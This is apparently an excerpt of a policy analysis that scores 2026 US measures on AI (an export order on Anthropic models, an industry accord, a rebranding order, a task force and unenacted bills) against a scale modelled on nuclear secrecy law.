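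Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to watch for abuse. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a model. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

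Anthropic was losing money and customers while it made this case, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution. But its claim about GPT-5.5 was specific enough for other researchers to check, and the government published nothing to counter it. The way the order ended does not settle the matter, because officials may have overreacted and then retreated, or may have obtained changes they chose not to describe.

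The department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only, leaving Fable 5 restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 27 June that a second letter had lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick had decided that the safeguards against the model reaching the wrong people were now adequate. Mythos 5 had fewer built-in safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because officials could name the organisations that would have it.

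On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Scoring the June order

The order belongs under foreign exchange, where a 3 fits best. Its wording suggests a 2, because Anthropic could apply for a licence. But its reach suggests a 4, because it covered every foreign person worldwide and made no exception for allies, much as Congress made none for Britain in 1946. By late June the order had become a general ban with exceptions for approved recipients, which is how the scale describes a 3. The abandoned rule of January 2025, which also worked through licences, would have scored 3 too.

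The chip licences bound all five developers at severity 2 all year, which gives foreign exchange a sustained score of 2. The order raised the severity to 3 for one of the five, Anthropic, for 18 days, which adds 1 × 0.2 × 18 ÷ 365 = 0.01. The sustained score is therefore 2.01, and the peak is 3. On its own, the order has a sustained score of 3 × 0.2 × 18 ÷ 365 = 0.03.

The permission score leaves out the export order because the letter did not require approval to release a model to Americans, and the scores follow legal duties rather than side effects. The order could arguably count under permission as well, since a product Anthropic had already released became unavailable to everyone after an official objected. The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this because it limited only what officials could do under that section of that order, and the Commerce Department acted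 under export law.

Such a letter could also affect companies that did not receive one. Axios reported that OpenAI had also gone through government reviews of a model, which it called unsustainable. A developer that had just watched officials switch off a competitor's product would feel more pressure to agree to a voluntary review. The scale cannot measure that pressure, and a purely legal comparison probably understates what the government could get companies to do after June.

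### An unpublished framework and a signed accord

The 60-day period set by Executive Order 14409 ended on 1 August. A framework followed that month, but the government did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which developers joined or what they agreed to. This makes little difference to the scores. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already score 1 for permission because they promised in 2023 to test models before release. If xAI, the fifth company, joined on the first day, the sustained score for 2026 would rise from 0.85 to 0.88.

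On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

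At the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The board committee might restrain the kind of executive Gibbons worries about, one who decides alone, depending on who sits on it and whether it can overrule the chief executive. The auditors improve on the 2023 promises, which left each company to judge itself.

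None of the eight indicators fits the accord exactly. Permission is the closest, because the accord uses company controls and audits in place of official approval. A formal promise to the government scores 1 on that indicator. The accord doesn't change the scores of the four companies that had already made promises, but it adds xAI for the last 94 days of the year, which raises the sustained score from 0.80 to 0.85.

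### "Super intelligence" and the new task force

On the same day, Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their communications. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the new term has the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI. It therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. Existing laws, regulations and contracts kept their wording.

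The order also required Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. He had 60 days (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*), which gave him until 28 November. No public report shows that he submitted one, though he could have sent the president a draft privately.

How the government defines "super intelligence" could matter more than the change of name. The reach of nuclear secrecy depended on how Congress defined Restricted Data. If Congress ever restricted "super intelligence" as the executive branch now uses the term, the law would apply to most modern software.

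Trump then extended the campaign to private companies. After the midterm elections in November, he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a full rulemaking and could violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. The renaming scores 0 because it doesn't change who may build or use a model.

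On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer, leads it with three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

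Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the group's first tasks. The group must review how agencies learn about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, and suggest better ways to respond, including ways that use the government's existing powers. Within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should have in overseeing AI.

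Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The uranium work of 1939 began with a similar fear about Germany. The new group is also much more like that year's Uranium Committee than the commission of 1947. The committee's members had other government jobs and could only make recommendations.

By late November, the main public sign of related work was the Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November under a memorandum of 13 October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations, recommend priorities for prosecutors, advise on legislation and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum is mostly about criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. Executive Order 14409 had similarly directed prosecutors to give priority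 to existing laws against computer crime and fraud. Neither document created an offence, so the score for patents and penalties stays at 0.

The Force leaves the institution score at 1. It could rise to 2 if the February report led to a regulator with binding powers.

### Bills that stayed bills

The proposal closest in spirit to nuclear law came from the left. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), sets the threshold by what a system can do. The ban would apply to a system that met either of these tests:

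- it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

All advanced AI development would also stop until the new department wrote rules and procedures for reviewing models. Officials would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

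Sanders and Casar compare that sentence with current penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sentence is four times the ordinary maximum for making a nuclear weapon under the 1946 Act.

The bill also departs from the nuclear precedent on ownership. Congress reserved atomic weapons for the state, whereas Sanders and Casar would let "no person or entity" develop superintelligence, and they mention no exception for a government project in their summary. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead forecasts a state programme, although he shares their belief that the technology is too dangerous for companies to control.

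The first test would cause the most trouble in court. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far. Unlike the critical mass of plutonium, "a broad range" of tasks is not a physical quantity, so a developer could disagree in good faith with a prosecutor about whether a model had crossed that threshold.

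The ATOMIC Act would count it as an incident when a model generates Restricted Data, a category taken directly from nuclear law. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, accurate weapon design information from a chatbot might already be Restricted Data, because the definition does not depend on who produced the information. Nobody has tested whether the definition extends to machines.

A company would have difficulty spotting such an incident, because its testers could recognise a dangerous answer only by comparing it with classified information. They would need clearances for that, and the cleared experts mostly work for the Energy Department. In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden had already directed the department to run classified tests of this kind. A rule like this would protect existing nuclear secrets from AI models, but it would not make anything about training a model secret,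 so it would not change the information score.

Both bills score 0, as does a third, the Frontier Act, because Congress had enacted none of them. All three will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Sanders has said he intends to do so that month. According to *The Straits Times*, the midterms showed that voters held an unfavourable view of AI. That may help him find supporters, but his bill would still need the signature of a president who has resisted stricter regulation.

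### The scores for 2026

Each cell gives the peak score with the sustained score in brackets. The sustained scores assume that measures in force at the end of November last until 31 December.

| Indicator | 2025 | 2026 | Reason for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0 | 0 | No law or order made training methods secret. |
| Material | 1 (0.81) | 1 (0.80) | Four developers' promises of 2023 to protect their weights remained. |
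| Production | 1 (0.05) | 0 | The duty to report large computing clusters had ended in January 2025. |
| People | 2 (0.98) | 2 (1.00) | OpenAI staff with clearances worked with the nuclear weapons laboratories; three other developers' promises remained. |
| Permission | 1 (0.81) | 1 (0.85) | Four developers' promises to test models remained, and xAI signed the September accord. |
| Foreign exchange | 2 (2.00) | 3 (2.01) | Chip licences applied all year, and the June order bound Anthropic for 18 days. |
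| Institution | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tested models by agreement; the Super Intelligence Force could only recommend. |
| Patents and penalties | 0 | 0 | No special patent rules or crimes applied. |
| **Total** | **0.25 (0.18)** | **0.25 (0.18)** | |

Both totals are the same as in 2025, although much more happened in 2026. Foreign exchange rose by one point at its peak because of Lutnick's letter. Production fell by one because Biden's reporting duty had covered only the first 20 days of 2025, and Trump did not replace it.

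Some of these scores could reasonably be different. If the June order counts as a 4 for foreign exchange, the peak total is 0.28. Counting it under permission as well, at severity 2, brings the peak to 0.31, still less than half the total for the 1964 nuclear law. Scoring it as an ordinary licence requirement gives a peak of 0.22. The sustained total is 0.18 in every case because the order lasted such a short time.

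The sustained total for 2026 depends more on the promises of 2023 than on anything the government did in 2026. If those promises lapsed when Biden left office, the total falls to 0.11, and more than half of that comes from the chip licences of October 2022.
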